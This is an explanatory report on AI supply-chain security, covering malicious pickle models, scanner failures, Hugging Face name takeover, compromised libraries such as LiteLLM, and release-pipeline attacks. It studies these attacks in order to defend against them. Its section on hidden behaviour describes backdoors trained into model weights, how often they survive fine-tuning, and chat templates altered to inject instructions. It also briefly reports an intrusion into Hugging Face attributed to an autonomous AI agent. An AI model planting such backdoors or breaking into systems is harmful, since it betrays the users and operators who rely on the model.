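In 2025 Ji'an Zhou reported that a malicious file could run commands even in weights-only mode. He noted, in a report that Docker's *CVE-2025-32434* reproduces, that PyTorch's documentation described this mode as safe and that people used it for that reason. According to Tenable's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025), the flaw affected PyTorch 2.5.1 and earlier, and scores 9.3 out of 10 on the latest severity scale. Version 2.6, which turned the mode on by default, also fixed the flaw. The flaw mattered most to careful users of older versions,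 who had turned the mode on themselves and thought it protected them.

Those users need to update, but people often update slowly. After Keras fixed one of its loading flaws in version 3.9, Digregorio and colleagues found that people were still downloading versions from 2023 more often than most of the newer ones. Updating may not be enough either, since Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun (2026) claim in *ShadowPickle* to have found new attacks that get past weights-only loading and many scanners.

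Weights-only mode also rejects harmless models that need a function missing from the list. Kellas and colleagues checked 1,426 popular repositories that contained only pickle models and found that 219 (15.4%) had at least one model that would not load. Those 219 repositories had 79.6 million downloads in a month. One example is a model that finds names in English text, made with the flair library. Flair turns weights-only mode off so that its models will load, which gives users unrestricted pickle even if they never changed the setting.

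Kellas and colleagues' own tool, PickleBall, is designed to avoid this by making a separate list for each library. It analyzes the library's source code to find which functions the library's models need, and allows only those. In a test, it blocked all 84 malicious models and loaded 79.8% of the 252 harmless ones. This improves on a single fixed list, but users may well switch off a tool that blocks about one in five harmless models.

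### How many models could contain code, and how many do

In March 2025, Kellas and colleagues counted file formats across the 16,661 Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month. They found pickle files in 44.9% of the repositories, and 21% had no other format, including 29 of the 100 most downloaded. Users downloaded the pickle-only repositories more than 400 million times a month. Repositories that offered both pickle and safetensors had another 1.7 billion downloads, but a program that chooses the safetensors copy never opens the pickle file.

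An earlier count looks worse mainly because it uses a broader definition of "unsafe". *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* (2024) classed 59% of 22,834 model files as unsafe, including files in the NumPy and ONNX formats. *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (2025) also lists both formats among those that can carry an attacker's code. Kellas and colleagues accept that attackers could abuse ONNX in some settings but know of no real case. The two percentages therefore do not show that pickle became rarer between 2024 and 2025. Kellas and colleagues found that monthly downloads of pickle models were still rising.

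Almost all of these files are harmless, but several groups have tried to count the harmful ones. Digregorio and colleagues cite figures from the scanning company Protect AI. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (Ali and Case, 2026) gives its own results and those of an earlier project called MalHug. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports on a scan by a project called Malspark.

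| Scan | Amount checked on Hugging Face | Reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect AI, up to April 2025 | 1.41 million repositories | 51,700 models with "unsafe or suspicious" contents | 3.7% |
| MalHug | 705,000 models | 91 malicious models | 0.013% |
| Ali and Case, uploads from late March to early May 2026 | 105,000 models | 41 malicious models | 0.039% |
| Malspark, November 2026 | 3.27 million repositories | 5 malicious repositories | 0.00015% |

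Protect AI's share is about a hundred times Ali and Case's because it includes anything that looks suspicious, and many harmless models do. Malspark's is very low, perhaps because Hugging Face had already removed the malicious models that others had reported. Scans also miss threats they aren't designed to detect. Ali and Case found 41 malicious models among six weeks of uploads, so a user who picks a well-known model is very unlikely to download a malicious one by chance. The danger is greater for a user whom an attacker has directed to a particular repository.

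### What scanners catch and miss

Most scanners read a pickle file without running it and look for the names of functions that could do harm. A list of these names can't be complete, because Python and its libraries contain many functions that an attacker could misuse. The list also can't reliably separate safe models from harmful ones, because the same function may be harmless in one model and harmful in another.

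Early in 2025 the security firm ReversingLabs found malicious code in two Hugging Face models that the site's scanners had not marked as unsafe. In both models, the code opened a reverse shell. According to CNCF's *nullifAI*, the case showed that even a broken pickle file can be dangerous. Pickle carries out its instructions in order, so the malicious ones can finish before the loader reaches the broken part and stops. Hugging Face removed the models within 24 hours, and the scanner's developers updated it to recognise threats in broken files. ReversingLabs thought the models looked more like a test of the method than a real attack, because they did not imitate any popular model.

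Ali and Case measured how many of their 41 malicious models four existing scanners would have caught:

| Scanner | Share of the 41 caught |
|---|---|
| ModelScan | 29% |
| PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses | 56% |
| Fickling | 80% |
| ModelAudit | 93% |

Their own tool, ModelShield, runs each model in a separate process and records every request it makes to the operating system, such as opening a file or connecting to another computer. It then compares those requests with 195 patterns of harmful behaviour. This takes a median of 12.3 seconds per model, which is probably practical for a hub. ModelShield found all of the 41 models, so the comparison can't show how many it missed. It also can't detect code that stays inactive during the test. One of the 41, which opened a reverse shell, had been on Hugging Face for three days and had 108 downloads when ModelShield found it.

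Hugging Face runs several scanners and shows the most serious verdict. Digregorio and colleagues uploaded test models with the site's permission, several weeks after the flaws they used had become public. Combining scanners helped in one case, where only one recognised the attack. It also meant that harmless models with a certain custom component were labelled "Unsafe". Two malicious models were labelled "Safe" because no scanner supported their format. A label such as "not checked" would have been more accurate.

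Labels of this kind affect what people do. The researchers surveyed 53 people with experience of loading or sharing models, and 39 said they would feel more comfortable loading one from a hub with scanners. Average comfort with a short Keras program rose from 4.5 to 7.8 out of 10 when the program turned on safe mode. The sample is small, but the results suggest that a misleading label may do more harm than no label.

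### Names that attackers can copy or take over

In May 2026 a repository called Open-OSS/privacy-filter copied the description of a new OpenAI model almost word for word. It asked users to run a script, which downloaded a program that stole passwords from Windows computers. The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the repository reached the top of Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads in 18 hours. The security firm HiddenLayer, which found it, believes the attackers inflated the count to make the repository look trustworthy, so the number of victims is unknown. Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious Hugging Face Repository Typosquats OpenAI* reports that the firm advises anyone who ran the script to wipe the computer and replace every credential stored on it. Safetensors would not have prevented the attack, because users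 ran the script themselves.

An attacker can sometimes take over the genuine name as well. Programs usually fetch a model by its author's account name followed by the model's name. In 2025 Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that anyone could re-register the account names of some authors who had left Hugging Face. Suppose the railway's program downloads "smithlab/tickets" each time it starts, and the Smith laboratory deletes its account. The download fails until a stranger registers "smithlab" and uploads a different model called "tickets", which the program then uses. SecurityWeek adds that an attacker can also use names left behind when an owner transfers a model to another account.

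Old lists of image links that point to expired domains have the same weakness, since in both cases a name stays in use after its original owner no longer holds it. SC Media's *Hugging Face model namespace reuse poses AI supply chain risk* explains that an attacker can recreate the old model's full path. Unit 42 reported the problem to Hugging Face, Google and Microsoft, because cloud companies' catalogues may also fetch models by name. Unit 42 says the problem remains for anyone who relies on the name alone.

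Pinning, or requesting one exact version of a model, prevents the switch. Each version of a Hugging Face repository has an identifier computed from its contents, so a program that requests that version would get an error instead of the stranger's model. Keeping a private copy also prevents the switch, and it protects the railway if the original disappears.

### Behaviour hidden in the weights

A safe format stops a model file from running code but has no effect on what the model learned. If someone trained a backdoor into the railway's base model, converting the file to safetensors would leave it intact, because the backdoor is in the model's weights. ModelShield would not detect an assistant that recommends the dishonest ticket broker, because the assistant can write that recommendation without making any unusual request to the operating system.

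An attacker can also hide a change in the model's text settings. Many model files include a chat template, a pattern that turns a conversation into the single piece of text that the model reads. Someone who alters the template can add instructions to every conversation without running a program or changing a weight. The five malicious repositories that Faisal describes included templates altered in this way. They used GGUF, a format people often use to run language models on their own computers. Two of them also contained a Windows program stored after the last of the weights. The software that runs the model does not read that part of the file, so loading the model would not normally start the program. The railway's staff can read a template much more easily than they can find a backdoor in billions of weights.

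Someone who downloads a model often fine-tunes it, which might remove a backdoor by accident. The evidence is mixed:

| Study | Later training | How often the backdoor still worked |
|---|---|---|
| *Malice in Agentland* (2025) | Fine-tuning on thousands of clean examples | Over 90% in one test, 100% in another |
| *MetaBackdoor* (2026) | Fine-tuning on an unrelated task, sorting news articles | About 40% |
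| Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, ordinary backdoor | Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 20% |
| Zhan and colleagues, backdoor designed to last | The same | 76% |

The high figures in *Malice in Agentland* come from models in which a quarter or a half of the original fine-tuning examples were poisoned. The maker of a model can easily poison that many, but an outsider who plants web pages never could. Zhan and colleagues' results, from a model with 7 billion weights, show how much an attacker gains by preparing a model before releasing it. The backdoor in *MetaBackdoor* hardly affected ordinary performance, as in Hu and colleagues' study. The fine-tuned model sorted 91.55% of news articles correctly, compared with 91.68% for one without the backdoor.

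So training on the railway's 20,000 answered letters may weaken a backdoor, but the company should not count on it. Training aimed at removing backdoors works better. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) tested a method for developers who don't know whether their model has a backdoor or what its trigger is. The developer trains a new backdoor into the model, with a trigger and response they choose, then trains the model to ignore that trigger, hoping this also removes any older backdoor.

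Adding the new backdoor erased the old one in about 56% of 115 experiments. In the others, the old backdoor survived at least partly, or its trigger began to set off the new response. After the second step, the old backdoor worked less than 5% of the time in 35 of 40 cases. Attackers can make removal harder by planting several backdoors at once, which lowered the share erased in the first step to about 36%. Huang and colleagues tested only one model, with 8 billion weights, and found traces of the old trigger inside it even after successful removal. The method is promising, but a developer who doesn't know the old trigger has no direct way to confirm that the old backdoor is gone.

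### How far a tampered base model reaches

Fine-tuning adjusts a model's existing weights, so whatever it does not disturb remains. Other ways of deriving a model change even less. Quantization rounds the weights so that the model needs less memory, and a quantized copy of a backdoored model will probably keep the backdoor. An adapter adds a small set of new weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. People can also merge several models by combining their weights.

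*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) mapped these relationships among 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. IBM's language model Granite 3.1 had 146 known descendants over five generations. IBM's own version had 18 direct descendants, 13 of them quantized copies and five of them fine-tuned models. The other 128 all descended from two of the fine-tuned models. A backdoor added to either of those two could have reached many models whose users thought of them as IBM's.

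Laufer and colleagues show two model families with considerably more members than Granite's. But *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that only 7% of downloads go to models at least two derivations removed from an original. Most users are therefore within one step of an original model, which makes the originals the most valuable targets.

Family trees of models show where a backdoor could spread, but they don't show whether it would. Laufer and colleagues found that related models resemble each other, but they compared the models' descriptions, licences and labels rather than their behaviour. Nobody in these studies planted a backdoor in a base model and followed it through several generations of real descendants. The trees also leave out any model whose uploader did not name its parent. Descriptions tend to get shorter with each generation, so problems may be hardest to trace in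 the later ones.

Repairing a tampered base model would also be slow. When the maintainers of a library fix a flaw, developers who use the library can install the new version. But a fix to a base model doesn't carry over to models already fine-tuned from it. If the makers of the railway's base model discovered a backdoor and released clean weights, the railway would have to repeat its fine-tuning on the clean model, and so would everyone else who had built on the old one.

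### The hub as a single point of failure

Hugging Face hosts most of the models in these studies, so a weakness in the site can affect many of them at once. For example, the site tried to make models safer by offering a service that converted pickle models to safetensors, but the service had to load each pickle file to convert it. HiddenLayer's *Hijacking Safetensors Conversion on Hugging Face* showed in 2024 that a malicious model could take over the service during this step. The attacker could then change any model submitted for conversion, and could propose changes to any repository on the site in the name of the service's official account, which owners had reason to trust.

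The owner of a repository still had to accept such a change. Users who wanted to convert a private model had less protection. HiddenLayer warned in *Supply Chain Vulnerability Impacts Millions of Users on the Hugging Face Platform* that an attacker could have stolen the access tokens they entered. It showed that the attack was possible but did not report a real one. In its audit a year earlier, Trail of Bits had found a similar weakness in the safetensors library, whose tool for converting PyTorch files could run an attacker's code.

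Programs use access tokens in place of passwords. A token with read permission can download an account's private models, and one with write permission can replace them. In 2023 the security firm Lasso Security found more than 1,500 working Hugging Face tokens that people had left in public code. Several hundred had write permission, including some for organisations behind widely used models, such as Meta. A thief with one of these could have replaced a model without needing a fake or abandoned account. Giving each token an expiry date and only the permission it needs limits what a thief can do with it.

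In July 2026 an intruder used a malicious dataset to get into Hugging Face's systems and obtained internal data and several credentials. Infosecurity Magazine attributes the intrusion to OpenAI's models. According to Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breached by autonomous AI agent* (2026), the company found no evidence that the intruder had altered public models or datasets, and verified that its published software was clean. It was still investigating and advised users to replace their tokens. Finding no evidence of altered models is weaker assurance than checking every model, but a user who had recorded a model's hash before July could check that model independently.

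Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, announced in September 2026 that it was buying Hugging Face. A richer owner could pay for more security staff, but the sale does not reduce the number of people who depend on one site. Nvidia will also control the rules and scanners of a hub where it publishes its own models.

### What a signed model proves

A hash published beside a model gives little protection if an attacker can change both. A digital signature addresses this because only someone with the maker's secret key can produce a valid one, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. In 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group that works on the security of open-source software, released a tool for signing models. It hashes every file in the model's folder and signs the list of hashes, so the signature covers the chat template as well as the weights.

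A thief with the makers' upload token could replace the railway's base model, but couldn't sign the new files as the makers without their signing key. The railway's program would reject the files if it were set up to require the makers' signature. If it accepts any valid signature, the stranger who re-registers "smithlab" can sign a malicious model with their own key and pass the check. The protection also fails if the makers keep the signing key on the same laptop as the upload token, because a thief could steal both.

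A signature does not show that a model's files are safe. The maker of a backdoored model can sign it, and an honest maker who fine-tunes a backdoored base model will sign the backdoor without knowing it. The signature on a base model also does not cover a fine-tuned version, because the weights have changed. The person who made the new version has to sign it and, ideally, record which signed model they started from. These records would be a more reliable guide to a model's origins than the descriptions uploaders write today.

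Signing seems to be rare on public hubs. Nvidia has signed the models in its own catalogue since 2025, but Digregorio and colleagues mention no signature checks among the protections that five large hubs document. Makers have little reason to sign models while hardly any users check signatures, and users can't insist on signatures while most models have none. A hub could change this by clearly showing which models have a valid signature and who signed them, as long as users didn't mistake this for another "Safe" label.

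## Software libraries: inherited flaws and malicious releases

The program that checks a model's signature shares the railway's server with a few hundred libraries, and malicious code in any of them might be able to disable the check. A library can contain an accidental flaw that an attacker later finds, or someone can publish a new version with malicious code. Users need to replace a flawed version quickly, but a malicious release harms those who update first.

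### How a library reaches a server

Suppose a programmer at the railway installs a library for building agents. Pip, the usual installer for Python, finds the newest version on PyPI that the programmer's instructions allow. It then does the same for each library that this version needs. If one library needs version 1.5 or later of a PDF reader and another cannot work with version 2.0 or later, pip takes the newest release between those limits. The outcome of this process, called version resolution, depends on what maintainers have published, so the same command can install different code from one day to the next.

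A package can run its own code at several points. Some packages come as source code with a build script, which pip runs during installation. Others come ready-built, and pip only copies their files into place. Each time Python starts, it also looks in its library folder for .pth files and runs certain lines in them as code. A package that adds such a file runs alongside every Python program that uses the same folder, even unrelated ones. Most library code runs later, when a program imports, or loads, the library. In each case, the code has the permissions of whoever started the program, as does code in a pickle file.

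### Known flaws in 52 language-model projects

Liu and colleagues counted the packages behind 52 open language models and checked those packages for known flaws. They took version histories from a public catalogue and 890 flaws from the database of Snyk, a security company. For each project with a file stating which package versions it needed, they checked whether the file allowed any flawed versions. They found that 25 of 33 projects (75.8%) allowed at least one, although elsewhere in the paper they count only 30 projects with such a file.

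Of the requirements that specified an exact version, 19.8% specified a flawed one, while 28.5% of those that gave a range allowed one. This does not show that exact versions are safer, because the researchers counted a range as flawed if it included any flawed version. A range such as "1.5 or later" could count even when pip would have installed a newer, repaired release, whereas pip cannot substitute a repaired release when the requirement specifies an exact version.

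Liu and colleagues did not test whether the projects ever call the faulty code, so these figures don't show how many projects were open to attack. Many of the flaws are also fairly mild. An attacker could use 262 of the 890 to crash or stall a program, and 29 to run code. TensorFlow (Google's machine-learning library), Django (a tool for building websites) and Ansible (a tool for managing servers) account for 632 of the flaws.

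The median flaw had been in released versions for 56.2 months before anyone announced it, compared with 39 months in an earlier study of Python packages in general. Liu and colleagues suggest this is because fewer people examine the libraries behind language models. TensorFlow may explain part of the difference, since it accounted for 200 of the 239 flaws announced in 2021, and a burst of attention to one old library could have raised the median. Because flaws last so long, reverting to an older version rarely avoids them. In the median affected package, 87.5% of versions contain at least one.

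Maintainers had released a fixed version before the announcement for 68.9% of the flaws. They fixed another 28% afterwards, with a median delay of 25 days, and never fixed the remaining 3.1%. When a language-model project updated a library because of a flaw, it typically did so 11 days after the fixed version came out. But only 9 of the 52 projects had a recorded change addressing a security flaw. The researchers searched for words such as "security" and "attack", so they would have missed updates described in other words. Some of these projects are probably unmaintained research code, and a company running the same model may well use newer libraries.

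### The kinds of mistake people report

The 295 advisories from January 2025 to January 2026 that Shifat and colleagues collected show which mistakes people find in this software. Their search for words such as "openai" and "langchain" also returned some unrelated packages. Of the 133 affected packages, 84 existed mainly to run or coordinate language models, and these accounted for 226 of the advisories.

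The most common mistakes were letting outsiders insert code (24 advisories), letting them insert commands (22), and loading untrusted data unsafely (22), as happens with careless use of pickle. All three were familiar long before language models, and the researchers found no new kind of coding mistake. This is encouraging because programmers already have tools and habits for preventing the familiar ones.

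Two researchers then independently labeled 100 randomly chosen advisories using a list of risks from OWASP, a software security nonprofit, and an advisory could have several labels. "Supply chain" was the most common label, with 44 advisories. "Excessive agency", which means that a model has more power to act than it should, had 20, and "prompt injection", in which text manipulates a model, had 18.

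OWASP's supply-chain category covers weaknesses in third-party components, whether or not an attacker put them there, so the figure of 44 can include accidental flaws. The most common coding mistake under this label was one that lets an attacker run commands, which a programmer can easily make by accident.

Only seven of the 100 advisories concerned poisoned data or models, partly because the researchers used GitHub's advisories, which describe flaws in packages. Someone who discovered planted pages in a training set would have no package to report. The advisories also omit undiscovered flaws. Of the 162 advisories for PyPI packages, 30 had no fix when the researchers collected them.

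### One mistake in several model servers

Large models often run as several processes, sometimes on different machines, that exchange data. Many model servers do this with ZeroMQ, a library for passing messages. Its Python version includes a function that unpickles whatever arrives. If a server uses this function on a connection that does not check the sender, anyone who can reach the connection can send a pickle that runs commands.

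In *ShadowMQ*, Oligo Security describes finding this mistake in Meta's Llama Stack in 2024 and then in one model server after another. The table shows the situation when Oligo published its findings in November 2025.

| Program | Repair | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Stack (Meta) | Replaced pickle with JSON | October 2024 |
| vLLM | Switched to a newer engine without the flaw by default | May 2025 |
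| TensorRT-LLM (Nvidia) | Required a code that only a holder of a shared secret can compute | May 2025 |
| Max Server (Modular) | Replaced pickle with a format for data | June 2025 |
| SGLang | Incomplete | – |
| Sarathi-Serve (Microsoft research) | None | – |

Oligo attributes the spread to copying. The vulnerable file in SGLang begins with a note that it was adapted from vLLM, and Modular borrowed from both. The evidence of copying is weaker for Meta and Nvidia. The function's documentation gives little warning of the danger, so teams could have made the same mistake independently.

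Copied code does not appear in a list of dependencies. If vLLM's maintainers announce a flaw, a tool that checks the railway's libraries against the announcement will not detect the same lines in SGLang, and updating vLLM will not fix them there. Neither Liu's nor Shifat's team could have counted this kind of dependence from package lists.

The Hacker News' *Researchers Find Serious AI Bugs* (2025) gives two severity scores for Meta's flaw, 6.3 and 9.3 out of 10. The danger to a company depends heavily on whether strangers can reach the connection. Oligo found thousands of ZeroMQ connections open to the public internet, but it searched for ZeroMQ in general, and only some of the connections clearly belonged to model servers. Oligo, which sells software for detecting such attacks, demonstrated the attack on two of the programs and does not report a real one. An intruder on a model server could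 copy its secrets or change the answers it sends.

### torchtriton and Ultralytics

PyTorch offers a stable version for ordinary use and a nightly version with the latest changes. In December 2022, the nightly version for Linux required a library called torchtriton, which PyTorch hosted on its own download site. An attacker uploaded a different package to PyPI under the same name. Pip checked both sites and gave priority to the copy on PyPI. Like re-registering an abandoned account name on Hugging Face, this attack didn't require a stolen password.

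According to PyTorch, anyone who used pip to install the nightly version on Linux between 25 and 30 December received the stranger's package. When imported, the package collected the user's login keys, up to 1,000 files from their home folder, and the machine's environment variables, where many programs keep credentials, and sent everything to an outside server. PyTorch did not import the package by default, and the stable version was unaffected. Wiz's *PyTorch nightly torchtriton dependency compromise* (2022) reports that the uploader denied malicious intent and claimed to have deleted the data. PyTorch's developers renamed the library and registered a placeholder on PyPI.

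Two years later, attackers put malicious code into four releases of Ultralytics, a library for recognising objects in images. According to PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024), they first tampered with files that the project's automated build stored for reuse. For the later releases, they used an upload token that the project probably no longer needed but had never cancelled. Schulz, Tracey and colleagues report in *Ultralytics Python Package Compromise Deploys Cryptominer* (2024) that the code used victims' computers to mine cryptocurrency and that the malicious releases were available for over 12 hours.

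### How attackers reached LiteLLM in March 2026

The attack on LiteLLM, the gateway library, began with Trivy, a free program from Aqua Security that searches software for known flaws. LiteLLM's release pipeline, the automated steps that test, build and publish the library, ran Trivy as a check.

Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) traces the attack to late February, when attackers exploited a faulty setting in Trivy's automation and took a privileged access token. Aqua disclosed this on 1 March and replaced its credentials, but missed some. On 19 March the attackers used the remaining access to publish Trivy 0.69.4, which stole credentials while running its normal scan. That version was available for about three hours and 20 minutes.

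The attackers also changed a companion tool that runs Trivy inside GitHub's automation. Projects select a version of this tool by its label, and the attackers moved 76 of the 77 labels to altered code. As a result, even projects that had used the same version for years ran the attackers' program. The scan still produced its usual results, so nothing looked wrong.

Korolevski and Polkovnychenko (2026), in *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim*, explain that LiteLLM's pipeline installed the newest version of Trivy on every run, without pinning a version or hash. LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), write in *Security Townhall Updates* that two other causes were that all steps of the pipeline shared one environment and that this environment contained long-lived credentials for publishing releases. Trivy could therefore read the PyPI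 upload credential, which it did not need.

None of these accounts gives the time of the theft. If the pipeline fetched Trivy 0.69.4 while it was available, the attackers took the credentials on 19 March and waited more than four days to use them. Aqua published guidance and safe versions on 20 March. LiteLLM's developers could still have stopped the attack then by replacing every credential the scanner could read.

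On 24 March at 10:39 UTC, the attackers uploaded LiteLLM 1.82.7 to PyPI, and 1.82.8 soon afterwards. They bypassed the pipeline and did not change the public source code. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), people who installed the library from the source code on GitHub were safe. As with XZ Utils, someone who read only the source code would have found no sign of the attack.

Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) explains that the two versions carried the same malicious program but started it differently. Version 1.82.7 had it in the file that runs the gateway, so it ran only if other code loaded that file. Version 1.82.8 also added a .pth file, so the malicious program ran whenever Python started, even if nobody ever used LiteLLM on that machine.

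The malicious program collected credentials, encrypted them so that only the attackers could read them, and sent them to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's. It also installed a second program, which checked a server about every 50 minutes for new code to run. On Kubernetes, a system that runs software across a group of machines, it tried to spread to every machine in the group.

Many victims may never have chosen LiteLLM, because agent frameworks and other tools install it as a transitive dependency. People who ran the official container image, which bundles the gateway with its libraries, were unaffected because the image's makers had pinned those libraries to specific versions.

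On 27 March the attackers published two malicious versions of telnyx, a library for telephone services. Datadog links the attacks on Trivy, LiteLLM and telnyx to others on npm packages and on the security company Checkmarx, all within nine days. In the npm attacks, a program used each stolen token to find the packages that the token's owner could publish, then automatically published malicious versions of them.

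### How many installations took the newest version

PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) puts the number of downloads of the two bad LiteLLM versions at over 119,000. The first complaint reached PyPI 1 hour 19 minutes after the upload, and 2 hours 32 minutes passed between the upload and the quarantine that stopped further downloads. People normally install LiteLLM 15 to 20 million times a week, which PyPI converts to about 1,700 times a minute. PyPI estimates from these figures that 40% to 50% of installations had no fixed version and took the newest one:

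(119,000 / 152 minutes) / 1,700 ≈ 783 / 1,700 ≈ 46%

LiteLLM puts the exposure at about 40 minutes in its notice. That would mean 2,975 downloads of the bad versions a minute, well above the normal rate for all versions together. PyPI's longer figure is more credible, both because of this rate and because PyPI carried out the quarantine itself, though neither organisation explains the discrepancy. The discrepancy matters to anyone checking whether they were affected. If PyPI's count starts at 10:39, the bad versions were available until about 13:11, but the scripts in the notice for searching build records cover jobs only up to 12:44 by default. Elsewhere in the notice, LiteLLM tells users to consider any installation before 16:00, which is safer.

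The 46% is a rough estimate because PyPI's normal rate is an average that includes nights and weekends, while the attack took place on a Tuesday, during working hours in Europe. If people were installing LiteLLM at twice the average rate then, the share would be 23%. The 46% is also a share of installations. An automated build that reinstalls everything many times a day is counted each time, so neither this share nor the 119,000 downloads shows how many victims there were.

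A company that updated once a week at a random moment had a 1.5% chance (152 of the week's 10,080 minutes) of installing a bad version.

### What the attackers took

The malicious program in LiteLLM searched for cloud credentials, database passwords, login keys, cryptocurrency wallets and the settings files where programs keep their keys. For the railway, these could include the key for the commercial provider and the token for uploading its fine-tuned model. Removing the library would not have been enough, because the attackers would still have the credentials and might still have a program on the server. Datadog advises victims to replace every credential an affected program could reach, review anything they recently published from affected machines, and rebuild critical systems.

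The attackers in the torchtriton, Ultralytics and LiteLLM cases compromised machines and took files, computing power and credentials. No published account of these attacks reports any change to a model's behaviour.

The lack of reported manipulation is less reassuring for LiteLLM than for the other two. Some victims ran the malicious code inside the gateway, which handles every question and answer, and the second program could have fetched anything the attackers wanted to run there. When Korolevski and Polkovnychenko examined the server, it was giving out only a placeholder link. Manipulation through stolen tokens is harder to rule out, because a thief could use one weeks later to replace a model on a hub.

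### Pinning, lock files and waiting periods

LiteLLM's makers responded by pinning Trivy to version 0.69.3, among other changes. Pinning a version keeps out a bad new release, but it covers only the packages the programmer listed, so pip still chooses fresh versions of their transitive dependencies. Someone with enough access may also be able to point an existing version number at different code, as the attackers did with Trivy's companion tool.

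A lock file deals with both weaknesses by recording the exact version and hash of every package, including the transitive ones. The installer rejects any file that does not match. PyPI warns that the output of the common command "pip freeze" is not a lock file, because it leaves out the hashes. For tools on GitHub, a project can get similar protection by naming the exact commit, a saved state of the code whose identifier is a hash. GitHub's "Immutable" badge is no substitute for naming the commit, because Aqua found that the badge appeared beside the altered labels.

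A lock file's protection depends on when it was created. If the railway's programmer had created one at noon on 24 March, it would probably have recorded the malicious LiteLLM release and its hash, and every later installation would have requested the same file.

A waiting period makes the installer ignore any version published in, say, the last three days. PyPI recommends this, and pip and a newer installer called uv support it. A three-day wait would have avoided the bad versions of LiteLLM and those of telnyx, which were available for 3 hours 42 minutes. Aqua says the malicious Trivy release did not affect its commercial product because it adds open-source changes to that product only after a delay and a security review.

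| Problem | Exact version number | Lock file or commit hash | Three-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 | Blocks them if the user pinned LiteLLM itself | Blocks them if made earlier | Blocks them |
| Trivy's moved labels | Does not help | Blocks the altered code | Fails if it relies on the code's stated date, which the attackers copied from the original |
| torchtriton | Depends on the number the stranger chose | Blocks it if made earlier | Blocks it for about three of the five days |
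| A flaw in the installed version | Keeps it until someone changes the number | Keeps it until someone updates the file | Delays the repair |

The last row shows the drawback of waiting to update. When maintainers publish an urgent repair, attackers can compare the new version with the old one and find the flaw. Updating a lock file need not take long if a tool such as Dependabot proposes the change automatically, but someone still has to accept it. A strict three-day wait leaves a company exposed for three days even if its staff are ready to update at once.

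PyPI therefore advises combining a waiting period with a scanner for known flaws. Dependabot and a similar tool, Renovate, skip the wait for security updates by default, and a programmer can also override it by hand. These exceptions depend on someone announcing the flaw. If a fix comes out before the announcement, as most did in Liu and colleagues' data, the tools will probably treat it as an ordinary new version and wait. The delay is less dangerous then, because fewer attackers know what to look for.

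Waiting also relies on somebody else noticing the problem. PyPI received 13 reports about LiteLLM from worried users, some of whom had presumably installed it. If everyone waited three days, fewer users would be able to notice a problem. Security researchers who scan new uploads can partly replace these users, since they don't need to run a package on a working system. Warnings from a group of reporters trusted by PyPI triggered an automatic quarantine of telnyx, but it still took over an hour longer to happen than LiteLLM's quarantine.

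## Release pipelines and what signatures prove

Lock files and waiting periods protect users once a malicious version is on a registry. Maintainers can try to keep it off the registry by protecting the release pipeline. In 2026 attackers got through two pipelines that used up-to-date protections, TanStack's in May and LiteLLM's in October, and both times the malicious files had valid signatures.

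### What a pipeline does and why it holds credentials

Many open-source projects keep their source code on GitHub together with workflows, which are files that list steps for GitHub to run automatically. When a maintainer starts a release, GitHub sets up a temporary machine, copies the code onto it, fetches the dependencies, runs the tests, builds the package and uploads it to a registry. Other workflows run at other times, for example to test a change that a stranger has proposed.

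The release job needs permission to publish, and anyone with that permission can run code on every computer that installs the next version. The same job runs a lot of other people's code, such as test tools, build tools and dependencies. LiteLLM lost its upload credential this way in March, because a scanner in the pipeline could read it.

Someone who steals a stored upload token can use it from any computer for as long as it remains valid. Trusted publishing removes the need for a stored token. The maintainers tell the registry in advance which repository and workflow may publish a package. During a release, GitHub gives the job an identity token, a short-lived signed statement that identifies the job's repository and workflow. The registry checks this statement before letting the job publish. Dholakia's *Announcing CI/CD v2 for LiteLLM* lists trusted publishing among the changes LiteLLM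 made after March, because it leaves no long-lived credential to steal.

The registry also has to identify the right repository. *How AI coding tools could amplify software supply-chain attacks* (Adebayo, 2026) reports that the security company Bloom found npm was recognising trusted repositories by name instead of by permanent ID. This exposed more than 1,500 packages to an attack that required no stolen credentials. As with Hugging Face's abandoned account names, a repository's name can pass to someone else. GitHub, which owns npm, released a fix on 2 October 2026, almost four months after Bloom reported the problem.

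A job can also use its identity token to sign a provenance attestation, a record of which build system made a file and from which source code. The attestation includes the file's hash, so nobody can attach it to a different file. If PyTorch's installer had required an attestation naming PyTorch's own repository, it would have rejected the stranger's torchtriton, because the stranger could not have produced one. The same requirement would have blocked LiteLLM's malicious releases in March, which the attackers uploaded without using the pipeline. To meet it, the attackers would have had to get inside the pipeline, as the attackers at TanStack did two months later.

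### How attackers got inside TanStack's release job

TanStack is a family of JavaScript libraries for building web applications. On 11 May 2026 attackers published 84 malicious files across 42 of its npm packages. The attack had three steps, according to an analysis by the group behind SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a standard that grades how well a build is protected against tampering.

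1. **Outside code ran in a trusted workflow.** TanStack had a workflow that measured how much a proposed change would add to the size of its code. To do this, it ran the proposed code, and its settings gave that code the standing of TanStack's own repository. The attackers only had to propose a change, and their code ran.
2. **A shared cache carried the code into the release job.** To save time, workflows store downloaded packages in a cache and reuse them in later runs. GitHub let the size-measuring workflow and the release workflow share one cache. The attackers' code altered the stored packages under the label that the release workflow would look for, and the next release job loaded them.
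3. **The code took the job's identity token.** The release workflow had permission to request a token for publishing. The attackers' code found the token in the machine's memory and used it to publish directly to npm, skipping the conditions that the workflow set for a release.

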